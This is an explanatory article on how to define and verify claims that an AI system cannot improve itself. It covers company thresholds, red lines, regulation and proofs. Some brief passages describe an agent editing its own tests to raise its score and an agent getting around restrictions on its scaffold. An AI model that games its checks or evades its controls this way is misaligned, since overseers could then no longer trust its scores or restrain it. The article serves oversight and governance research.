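# How to verify that an AI system cannot improve itself

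## What the claim "this system cannot improve itself" says

An AI system improves itself when its own work makes it, or the system that replaces it, score better on some stated measure. The work can be as small as a coding assistant saving a note about a mistake to avoid repeating it, or as large as a model designing and training its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. Several AI companies think they are close to this, and many of their employees want a way to slow it down. Slowing it down would require evidence that a given system cannot improve itself, or is not doing so, and few researchers work on producing such evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that measurement reliable enough for governance was the least studied area of the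 field.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, scores its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the scores. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights ordinarily don't change during inference, so a model in everyday use keeps nothing from a conversation unless something outside the weights stores it.

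That something is usually part of the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. The scaffold is everything around the model: its instructions, the tools it can call, its stored memory, and the code that controls when the model runs again and when it stops. A model that answers once and halts becomes an agent when a scaffold lets it read a file, choose an action, see the result and carry on until the task is done. The scaffold is mostly text and code, which people can inspect and edit. The agent can often edit it too, which Chen and colleagues regard as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

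### Where the "self" ends

In a hypothetical example, an AI company runs a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent has one model with fixed weights and a scaffold that lets it read a code base, edit files, run tests and keep a folder of notes. In its first week, it fixes 40% of bugs. It writes notes on how the code base fits together and a script that traces crashes to their likely source. By the fourth week, it fixes 48%. Meanwhile, the company trains its next model on records of the successful fixes, and its engineers have the agent speed up the code that runs their training jobs.

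Whether this system has improved itself depends on what counts as part of the system. If only the model counts, it has not improved itself, because its weights are the same on the last day as on the first. Anyone with both weight files can confirm this by comparing them.

If the "self" is the model with its scaffold, it has improved by eight points. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for systems that modify themselves, keep the changes, and use the updated version for later tasks and further modifications. The notes folder meets the first two conditions, but a draft that the agent corrects and then discards fails the second. Some research systems go much further than keeping notes. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the code that performs the task and the code that modifies the agent form a single, fully editable program.

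The answer changes again if the system's boundary includes the whole line of successive models. The present model never changes, but its work becomes training data for the next one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was describing such a line when he wrote that each version of the company's model Claude might build the next without human involvement, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

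The widest boundary includes the whole company, so the "self" contains engineers, agents, test suites and data centers. Faster training code improves this "self" because it makes every later model cheaper to produce. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that such a system can improve recursively without any one AI rewriting itself, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. They also warn against inferring too much from AI's help with research, which may never feed back on itself. Even a loop that does feed back may still depend on people at every step.

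Companies also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to the Associated Press explainer *What is recursive self-improvement?* (Fortune, 2026), some include any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that a modest version has gone on for years, since people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Most leading developers could honestly say that their systems do not improve themselves under the strict definition, but none could under the loose one.

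In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) turns this vagueness into an objection by asking what the "self" in the phrase is. He takes from Chen and colleagues the idea that every improvement loop relies on an automatic signal in place of human judgment, and concludes that self-improvement is only as good as the signal someone has installed for a given task. In the coding example, that signal is the test suite, which human programmers wrote. The tests are a fixed outside standard if the agent cannot edit them, but an agent that can edit them could also raise its score by making them easier, which would make the score a poor measure of its progress.

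Salvaggio is arguing against forecasts of explosive progress. But if the "self" is too vague to support a prediction of runaway improvement, it is also too vague to support an assurance against it. A company that wants a reassuring answer could draw the narrowest boundary around the "self".

The meaning of "self" in self-improvement has been ambiguous since the idea first appeared. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM, defined learning as changing one's procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to get better, and called it "type II" learning when the method of making those changes improves too. In 1965, in the best-known form of the argument, he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines,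 and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His "self" was a succession of machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" was a single program, which LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes as rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that as soon as such a system has any intelligence, it can use that intelligence to build more. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the single program a mathematical form. His Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its own code and hardware, searches for proofs, and rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Good's version survives in plans to have one model build the next, and Schmidhuber's in agents that edit their own scaffolds, although these agents test their edits instead of proving them useful.

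### Four readings of "cannot"

The word "cannot" is as ambiguous as "itself". Someone who says that the coding agent cannot improve itself may mean that it lacks the ability, so its score would not rise even if it had a month, plenty of computing, and write access to its scaffold and weights. Testers can support that claim only by trying hard to produce the improvement and failing. Trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more computing is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes any system look incapable. A better tool released next month can also overturn the finding.

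The company may mean instead that it has prevented the agent from improving itself. The scaffold files are read-only, the notes folder is cleared after every task, and the weights are stored on a machine the agent cannot reach. The agent may still have the skill to improve itself. This claim applies to only one installation, and it stops being true if the agent gets around the restrictions or someone copies the model to a machine without them.

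A weaker claim than either of these is that nobody has observed the system improving itself. For example, the logs might contain no scaffold edits and the monthly scores might be flat. This evidence has the advantage of describing actual use, while the other readings concern hypothetical cases. But it covers only the routes to self-improvement that someone monitored, and only for as long as they monitored them. The scores may also be flat because the agent never had a task that called for trying to improve itself.

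Finally, the claim may mean that the system has the ability and access to improve itself but would not choose to. The standard argument, set out in *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), is that a goal-seeking system has a reason to improve itself first, and to keep doing so, because a more capable system reaches almost any goal more easily. Salib (2026) disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that a more capable successor might not share the original system's goals and could threaten it, so the original has much the same reason for caution that people have about building AI more capable than themselves. He does not think this makes regulation unnecessary, because he regards self-improvement as only one of many paths to catastrophe.

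Even if Salib is right about motives, his argument provides little assurance because it concerns what a system would do on its own initiative. Companies already instruct AI systems to help improve AI systems, and an agent with no inclination to improve itself will probably still edit its scaffold when its operator tells it to.

One reading of the claim can easily be true when another is false. A weak model with full access to its own files may be unable to improve itself even though nobody has prevented it. A frontier model in a locked environment may be able to improve itself but be prevented from doing so. Its developer could truthfully say "cannot" while meaning only that the locks have held so far.

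### A claim specific enough to check

A claim of absence is a statement that a system does not improve itself, in enough detail for someone else to test. It must specify the six italicized terms in this sentence: "Within this *boundary*, by these *routes* and with these *resources*, the system does not raise its score on this *measure* by more than this *limit* during this *period*." The routes are the ways a system can change its own capability, namely scaffold edits, tools and memory, training data, weight changes, and research on successors. For the coding agent, the claim might look like this.

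| Part of the claim | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Boundary | One model and its scaffold, including the notes folder |
| Routes | Scaffold edits, tools and memory, training data that the agent writes for itself, weight changes; research on successors falls outside the claim |
| Resources | One server with eight AI chips, no internet connection, no human help |
| Period | 30 days from installation |
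| Measure | Share of bugs fixed in a fresh draw of 2,000 tasks that the agent has not seen and cannot edit, with equal computing per task |
| Limit | Five percentage points above the first-day score |

Most of these entries rule out a way the agent could score better without improving itself. Fresh tasks keep it from scoring well by remembering old answers. Equal computing per task matters because a model often does better when its operator lets it work longer on a problem, even though the system has not changed.

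The limit cannot be zero, because no finite test can show that a score has not moved at all. With a success rate near 40 percent, the standard error of a score on 2,000 independent tasks is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.5 points. A measured rise of up to roughly 2.4 points would therefore rule out a true rise of five or more at 95 percent confidence (one-sided). With only 100 tasks in each draw, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, and even a measured rise of zero could not support the claim. If the agent's improvement from 40 to 48 held up on fresh tasks, the claim would be false.

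What goes into the table depends on which of the four readings of "cannot" is meant. A company that claims its agent is unable to improve itself has to test it with generous resources, such as write access to everything and expert help. A company that relies on prevention lists only what its controls still allow, and has to show that the controls work. A claim based on observation can cover only a past period, and a claim about inclination has to state what instructions the agent received.

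A claim can also pass every check without addressing what people are worried about. For example, the claim in the table could be true of an agent that writes the training code for the company's next model.

### Who wants such evidence

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of red lines. The first, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The burden of proof is on developers, who should demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the line, for instance through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement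 on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specifies that developers owe this demonstration to their domestic authorities.

The Beijing wording is about ability, which is the hardest reading to establish, and it includes no measure of improvement and no limit on it. Taken literally, it would rule out an agent that keeps useful notes without asking anyone. The scientists presumably meant larger improvements, but a regulator would have to decide how much larger.

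By 2026 the demand had shifted from systems' abilities to companies' conduct. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that it expected to slow its own development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that verification would be difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Some critics doubted that the company meant it. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, as saying that Anthropic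 was promoting an option it had no plan to take.

The following month, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction risk from AI, thought the letter was far too soft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced his comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

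The think tank IFP objected instead that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies. It proposed naming the automated research activities that pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Once a company exceeded a threshold, it would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to other work, such as safety research or new applications. IFP also recommended building a fully verifiable data center, since a threshold is of little use if outsiders can't tell when a company has crossed it.

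The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. In its September 28 statement, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) backed a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Brakel also urged governments to invest in hardware verification that could support a future agreement including both the United States and China. A limit on *use* applies to the whole company, so an inspector who tested one agent on an isolated server would learn very little about whether the company was complying. The inspector would need to know what the company's other computers were doing.

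## Where developers, governments and researchers draw the line

The Beijing statement did not specify how much self-improvement would cross its red line. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have offered their own definitions. Some concern how an improvement process works and who checks it, while others concern how much research an AI system could take over or how fast AI is progressing. The definition determines what an inspector would need to examine. For example, an inspector could use access logs to check whether an agent had edited its own tests, but not whether AI progress had doubled in speed.

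### Who checks the changes

Chen and colleagues classified their 1,250 papers along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. A system may improve its behavior in deployment, which covers revised answers, temporary weight changes and edits to the scaffold. It may improve its weights, through a training phase that uses data or rewards it produced. It may improve the evaluator that decides which outputs count as better, such as a test suite or a second model acting as judge. Or it may improve the research process itself, for example by proposing hypotheses and running the experiments.

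The other axis is who or what validates the change. A person may review every change, as a programmer does when reading an AI's code before accepting it. Or an automatic signal may validate each change while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and Chen and colleagues expect the gains to level off. In open-ended improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, so nothing outside the loop stays fixed. Nearly all the papers surveyed study bounded refinement in which people audit the outcomes. But this is weak evidence about the leading AI companies, because outsiders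 see only the work those companies publish, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

An inspector could apply this distinction without measuring any capability, by checking whether the system could write to its evaluator and whether the evaluator had changed by the end. However, the distinction ignores speed and scale. If a company had its models design every successor but scored each one on the same human-written tests, the process would arguably still count as bounded. A student project in which a small model rewrites its own grading rubric would be closer to the open-ended kind.

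The classification also does not record a system's history. A system that improves its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods appears as three separate entries, with nothing to show that they are stages in one system's development. Chen and colleagues left this as an open problem because they knew of no way to measure such development.

### Routine development or recursive self-improvement

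Most other definitions depend on feedback from one system to the next. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about where such feedback would lead. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, adds the condition that the model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Under that condition, a company could stay outside the definition by having one employee approve each step.

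The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project to find thresholds that governments and companies could act on. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute expects this to happen gradually, through gains in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents. It says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development.

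Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's first article, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations, not only which models, call for stronger safeguards. The institute's definition relies mostly on the word "meaningfully" to make the first distinction. Programmers already use each generation of models to help build the next, so reusing an improved version isn't enough to set recursive self-improvement apart. The distinction has to depend on the size of the gain, for which the definition gives no number.

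One way around the problem is to draw several lines. A column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), proposes five levels with stricter rules at each:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra restrictions |
| 2 | Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs |
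| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the development process | A special license and continuous auditing |
| 5 | Improves itself recursively in full | No unsupervised development, and international assessment of any experiment |

The column places all publicly known cases below the fifth level. Because its scheme has several levels, a mistake about the level does less harm than a mistake about a single all-or-nothing line would. But the boundary between the third and fourth levels depends on what "most" of the development process means, and companies can measure that in hours, tasks or lines of code.

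### What would trigger the companies' thresholds

AI companies write capability thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than other fields. Either of two findings would meet the threshold.

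One threshold in Anthropic's policy is that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The company could reach this threshold without replacing anyone, because it concerns what the models are able to do. The evidence would have to cover all of the staff's work, including choosing which experiments are worth running. A model that wrote all the company's code but still needed people to set the research direction would not meet the threshold.

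The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires several things at once:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing or general productivity.
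- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together increase "effective" computing 9-fold. Two normal years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, since it doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic clarified the distinction in April because its earlier wording could be read either way.

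The comparison will become harder to make because once every researcher at a company uses AI, nobody can observe how fast the company would progress without it, and the estimate rests increasingly on old data. The policy partly allows for this by requiring only that AI's role be *plausible*. This makes the threshold easier to reach, and declaring it reached too early is safer than declaring it too late. Still, a company that preferred not to reach it could attribute much of its progress to new data centers, and outsiders would find that hard to dispute.

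OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks used other quantities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A productivity study could provide evidence of that. The "Critical" level meant fully automated AI research. One sign of it was an agent better than human research scientists. The other was a pace of improvement, sustained for several months, that produced the equivalent of a new model generation in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Someone could check the second sign by timing the improvements, given an agreed measure of a "generation".

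Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two levels. A model reached the acceleration level if people had used it to speed up AI development and progress had become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind described the underlying danger as the unsafe attainment or spread of other powerful models.

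If AI tripled the speed of progress at a company, that would meet Anthropic's threshold, provided the trend also pointed to further acceleration. It would fall well short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" level. It would probably count as "substantial" under Google DeepMind's wording, though that is a matter of judgment. "Below the threshold" can therefore describe very different situations, and the phrase is of little use without the company's name and the date of its policy.

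### Anthropic's declaration of November 10

Anthropic is the first test of how such a threshold works in practice. Before selling shares to the public, it had to describe its risks in filings with the US securities regulator. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of these disclosures. The first, from October 26, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, the company added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for automated research. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold.

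The company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, although this assessment was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

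The argument for counting expectations is that the available measurements come too late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished, and safeguards that depend on the scores come later still. The argument against is that forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. According to Zinner, the filing names no specific future models and gives no size or date for the expected acceleration. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publicly describing some material, including forecasts.

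A company with an "observe or expect" threshold can't show that it is below the line with flat scores alone, because it also has to defend a forecast. Google DeepMind's 2025 acceleration level, by contrast, required that progress had already sped up, so a declaration like Anthropic's would not have met it.

Anthropic doesn't commit to stop if it reaches the threshold. It plans to record all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations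 on its own. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has a model that reaches the threshold, or soon will, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause limits what customers can use, but the threshold concerns research inside the company, which can speed up whether or not customers get the resulting models.

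### Two thresholds from researchers

Clymer and colleagues developed their thresholds at a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. They wanted to work out what the Beijing red line would require, because it was unclear what counts as meaningful human approval.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering, meaning that it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This definition avoids counting lines of code, many of which may be unimportant. A company could estimate the loss from giving up its agents by taking them away from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks, but it would have to guess the loss from laying off half its staff. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking simpler indicators, such as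 the amount of code that agents write, the length of the tasks they can complete, and how useful technical staff say they are.

The second threshold concerns agents that can rapidly improve themselves or other AI systems until they have catastrophic capabilities. The definition attaches a rough limit to each part:

| Part of the definition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Rapidly | Within about a year |
| Catastrophic capabilities | Enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people |
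| Little computing | Less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time |
| Little human help | No more than a handful of people with generic technical skills |

This could happen if agents improved their own algorithms and so became better at improving algorithms. It could also happen with a fixed learning method, if a model wrote training data, learned from it, and then wrote better data. Clymer and colleagues regard both routes as speculative and say AI may never cross the threshold. A direct test would be dangerous, because a positive result would mean the testers had built a system with catastrophic capabilities. Evidence would therefore have to come from smaller experiments and extrapolation.

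Each threshold is a deadline for two safeguards. Before the first, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs. Before the second, they should be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from theft by people or AI systems. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", because most of these measures take more than two years to prepare, and a company that waited for clear evidence that it had crossed a threshold would start too late.

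### What European law counts

The European Union's AI Act mentions models that train other models, but sets no limit on the practice. Recital 110, part of the introductory text that explains the law's purpose, lists models "training other models" among possible large-scale risks. The Act's numerical threshold is for the computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

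The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law, published in July 2025, addresses self-improvement more directly. It lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying risks, and it requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model. But developers define their own levels of risk and decide what evidence would place a model in each. No specific finding about self-improvement triggers a duty under the code, whereas a training run above 10²⁵ operations does under the law.

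A count of training operations is much easier to check than a claim about the pace of research, but it misses a good deal. For example, an agent that becomes more capable by rewriting its scaffold uses no additional training computation, so it stays on the same side of the legal line.

### Why researchers disagree about red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, about whether such lines are a good idea. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The team found some participants through their papers or conference workshops, and others through personal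 contacts and recommendations. Because the sample was small and not random, the interviews are better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how common each view is.

Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but participants disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters of red lines saw difficulties. One researcher at a leading company expected it to be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Another participant worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least transparent.

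A forecaster at a nonprofit argued that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A red line set at a specific benchmark score, for example, is easy to check, but a model could exceed that score without being able to improve its successor, or stay below it while doing useful research of another kind. A red line at "autonomous self-improvement" matches that risk much better, but honest inspectors could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

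The thresholds already in use show the same tension. The European computing limit is concrete but has little to do with self-improvement. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is more relevant, but applying it requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

Almost all the participants favored transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much of their research AI companies have automated and more visibility into models that companies use only internally. Five clearly preferred this to rigid thresholds. One argued that AI might automate research without major consequences, in which case a ban would do harm with no benefit. Someone must still define what companies have to report, but a badly chosen reporting requirement is easier to correct than a badly chosen limit on research. Several imperfect measures together may also be harder to game than a single one.

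### Three hard cases

One participant used compiler optimization to illustrate why self-improvement is hard to define. A compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions, and a better compiler makes the same program run faster. If a model found a compiler change that made all of its company's training runs 10% faster, the company could do 10% more training with the same computers.

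In the example from Anthropic's policy, a normal year brings a 9-fold increase in effective computing. The compiler change is therefore worth log 1.1 / log 9, or about 4%, of a year's progress (roughly 16 days). Doubling the rate of progress would take about 23 such improvements in a year, each adding to the others and to the normal gains. An inspector who examined each change separately could approve all 23 as routine engineering, although a steady supply of them would not be routine by this standard.

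The coding agent saves its notes in memory, which is part of the scaffold, so Chen and colleagues would class the notes as an improvement in deployment, and as a closed loop if nobody reviews them. The loop would remain bounded as long as the agent can't edit the tests that measure its success. Under a threshold based on the pace of AI progress, the notes would barely matter if the agent repairs an online shop, but they could speed up work on the next model if it repairs the company's training software. The agent's tools and permissions might be identical in both cases, so the inspector would have to know what the code is for.

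The third case is a model that filters training data. It reads billions of documents and keeps those it rates as useful for training its successor. People wrote the instructions and may inspect a sample of the results, but they can't review every decision.

| Question | Compiler change | Saved notes | Data filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person approve it? | Yes, if an engineer reviews the code | Often not | The method, but not each decision |
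| Does a fixed outside standard judge it? | Yes, running time | Yes, if the agent can't edit the tests | Only if people test the successor independently |
| Can it help with the next improvement? | Yes, by making training cheaper | Yes, if later work uses the notes | Yes, if the successor does the next round of filtering |
| Could it alone double the pace of AI progress? | No | Very unlikely | Only if better data produced an exceptional gain |

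Of the three, the data filter comes closest to open-ended improvement. If each new model filters the data for the next, the models being improved set the standard for good data, and that standard changes with every generation. A set of tests that no model in the series can influence would keep the process bounded.

To find out how much the filter contributes, the company could train two small models with the same amount of compute, one on filtered documents and one on a random selection from the same collection. The difference between their scores would measure the filter's effect at that size. Repeating the comparison with each new model as the filter would show whether successive models were getting better at choosing data, which would make the improvement recursive.

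## What theory can prove about self-improvement

The Beijing statement on red lines listed mathematical proof as one way a developer could show that its systems will not improve themselves. A proof could cover every future run of a system, not just the runs measured in an experiment. But the best-known theorem in this area rules out any general method of checking.

### Rice's theorem

A program either stops at some point or runs forever. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which will happen for every program and every input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so the predictor cannot exist.

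Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behavior (the outputs it gives for its inputs) has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

To see what this means for self-improvement, suppose an inspector had a procedure that could read any agent's code and decide whether the agent will ever produce a successor that fixes more than 45% of a given set of bugs. Assume that at least one program that good exists. Someone could then take any unrelated program, M, and write an agent that does the following:

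1. Run M until it stops.
2. Print the code of the better bug fixer.

The agent produces a better successor if M stops, but never reaches the second step if M runs forever. The inspector's verdict would therefore reveal whether M stops. Since M could be any program, the procedure would solve Turing's problem, which no procedure can do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves the general theorem with the same construction.

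The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but an inspector may still be able to prove something about a particular program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The theorem also concerns a program's behavior, not its description. For example, Gumbau Mezquita notes that anyone can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

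The theorem also allows programs unlimited time, whereas a claim that an agent won't improve itself covers a fixed period. If that period is 30 days, an inspector could in principle settle the claim by running exact copies of the agent for 30 days on every possible series of inputs, but there are far too many series to try.

### Proofs about restricted systems

Suppose an agent can read its weights and scaffold but has no operation that writes to them, and its operator clears its memory after every task. A short proof shows that the weights and scaffold never change. None of the agent's operations alters them, so they stay the same after any number of operations, however capable the agent is.

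The proof assumes that the computer enforces the restriction, which somebody has to check separately. It also covers only the routes to self-improvement it includes, so the same agent could still, for example, write training data for its successor.

Proof is also possible, in principle, for any system with a finite number of states, where a state is everything the machine stores at one moment. A machine with 20 bits of memory has 2²⁰ states, or about a million. If it runs without randomness or new input, it must return to an earlier state within about a million steps and then repeat itself. An inspector can run it until it repeats and check whether it produces a better successor.

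But every extra bit doubles the number of states. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, so checking every state of a language model is infeasible.

A proof that uses the structure of the system can avoid this enumeration. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) built an agent that repairs small logic programs. In the simplest version, a program takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate combines the first two inputs, another combines the last two, and a final gate combines the results. Each gate is AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1). The agent may change the first two gates, but the final gate must stay AND.

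This agent can never produce the program "(first AND second) OR (third AND fourth)", even with a better search. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, that program gives 1, but all nine programs that the agent can write give 0. Their gate for the last pair is AND, OR or XOR, each of which turns two 0s into 0, and the final AND gate then gives 0 as well. The same argument works for larger programs of this kind.

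Lu then used 36,864 pairs of runs to measure how much a cleverer search reduces the number of calls to the checker. With eight inputs and every gate editable, an agent that tried candidates in order needed 1,094 calls on average. An agent that remembered which inputs had exposed earlier mistakes needed about ten, and never more than 35. Both could reach the same 2,187 programs. On a test that allowed 50 calls, the first agent would succeed about 2% of the time and the second every time.

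An agent that switched from the simple method to the better one would therefore have improved itself greatly without gaining access to any new programs. Lu's proof limits what an agent can reach, but not how fast its score can rise within that limit. The experiment also used no neural network, and the agent could only choose gates. A language model can write almost any text, so a comparable proof would have to rely on restricting where that text can go.

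Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses proof to permit changes to itself rather than to rule them out. It rewrites itself only after proving that making the rewrite now will yield more utility, such as total expected reward, than continuing to search for proofs. If the axioms about the machine and its surroundings are true, the rewrite is worth making by that measure.

An inspector can't tell from this whether the machine will ever rewrite itself. To rule that out, the inspector would have to show that the machine's axioms can't prove any rewrite useful. For consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic, no general procedure can decide which statements have proofs. Some rewrites may also be useful without the axioms being able to prove it, and the machine would never make those.

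### A trade-off in certification

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no method of certifying highly general AI systems can have all of these qualities:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies an unsafe system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every safe system.
- **Tractability:** the time it takes grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

A verification method can easily have any two of soundness, completeness and speed if it gives up the third. A method that rejects every system is sound and fast, and one that approves every system is complete and fast. Exhaustive search of a finite system is sound and complete, but it could take longer than the age of the universe.

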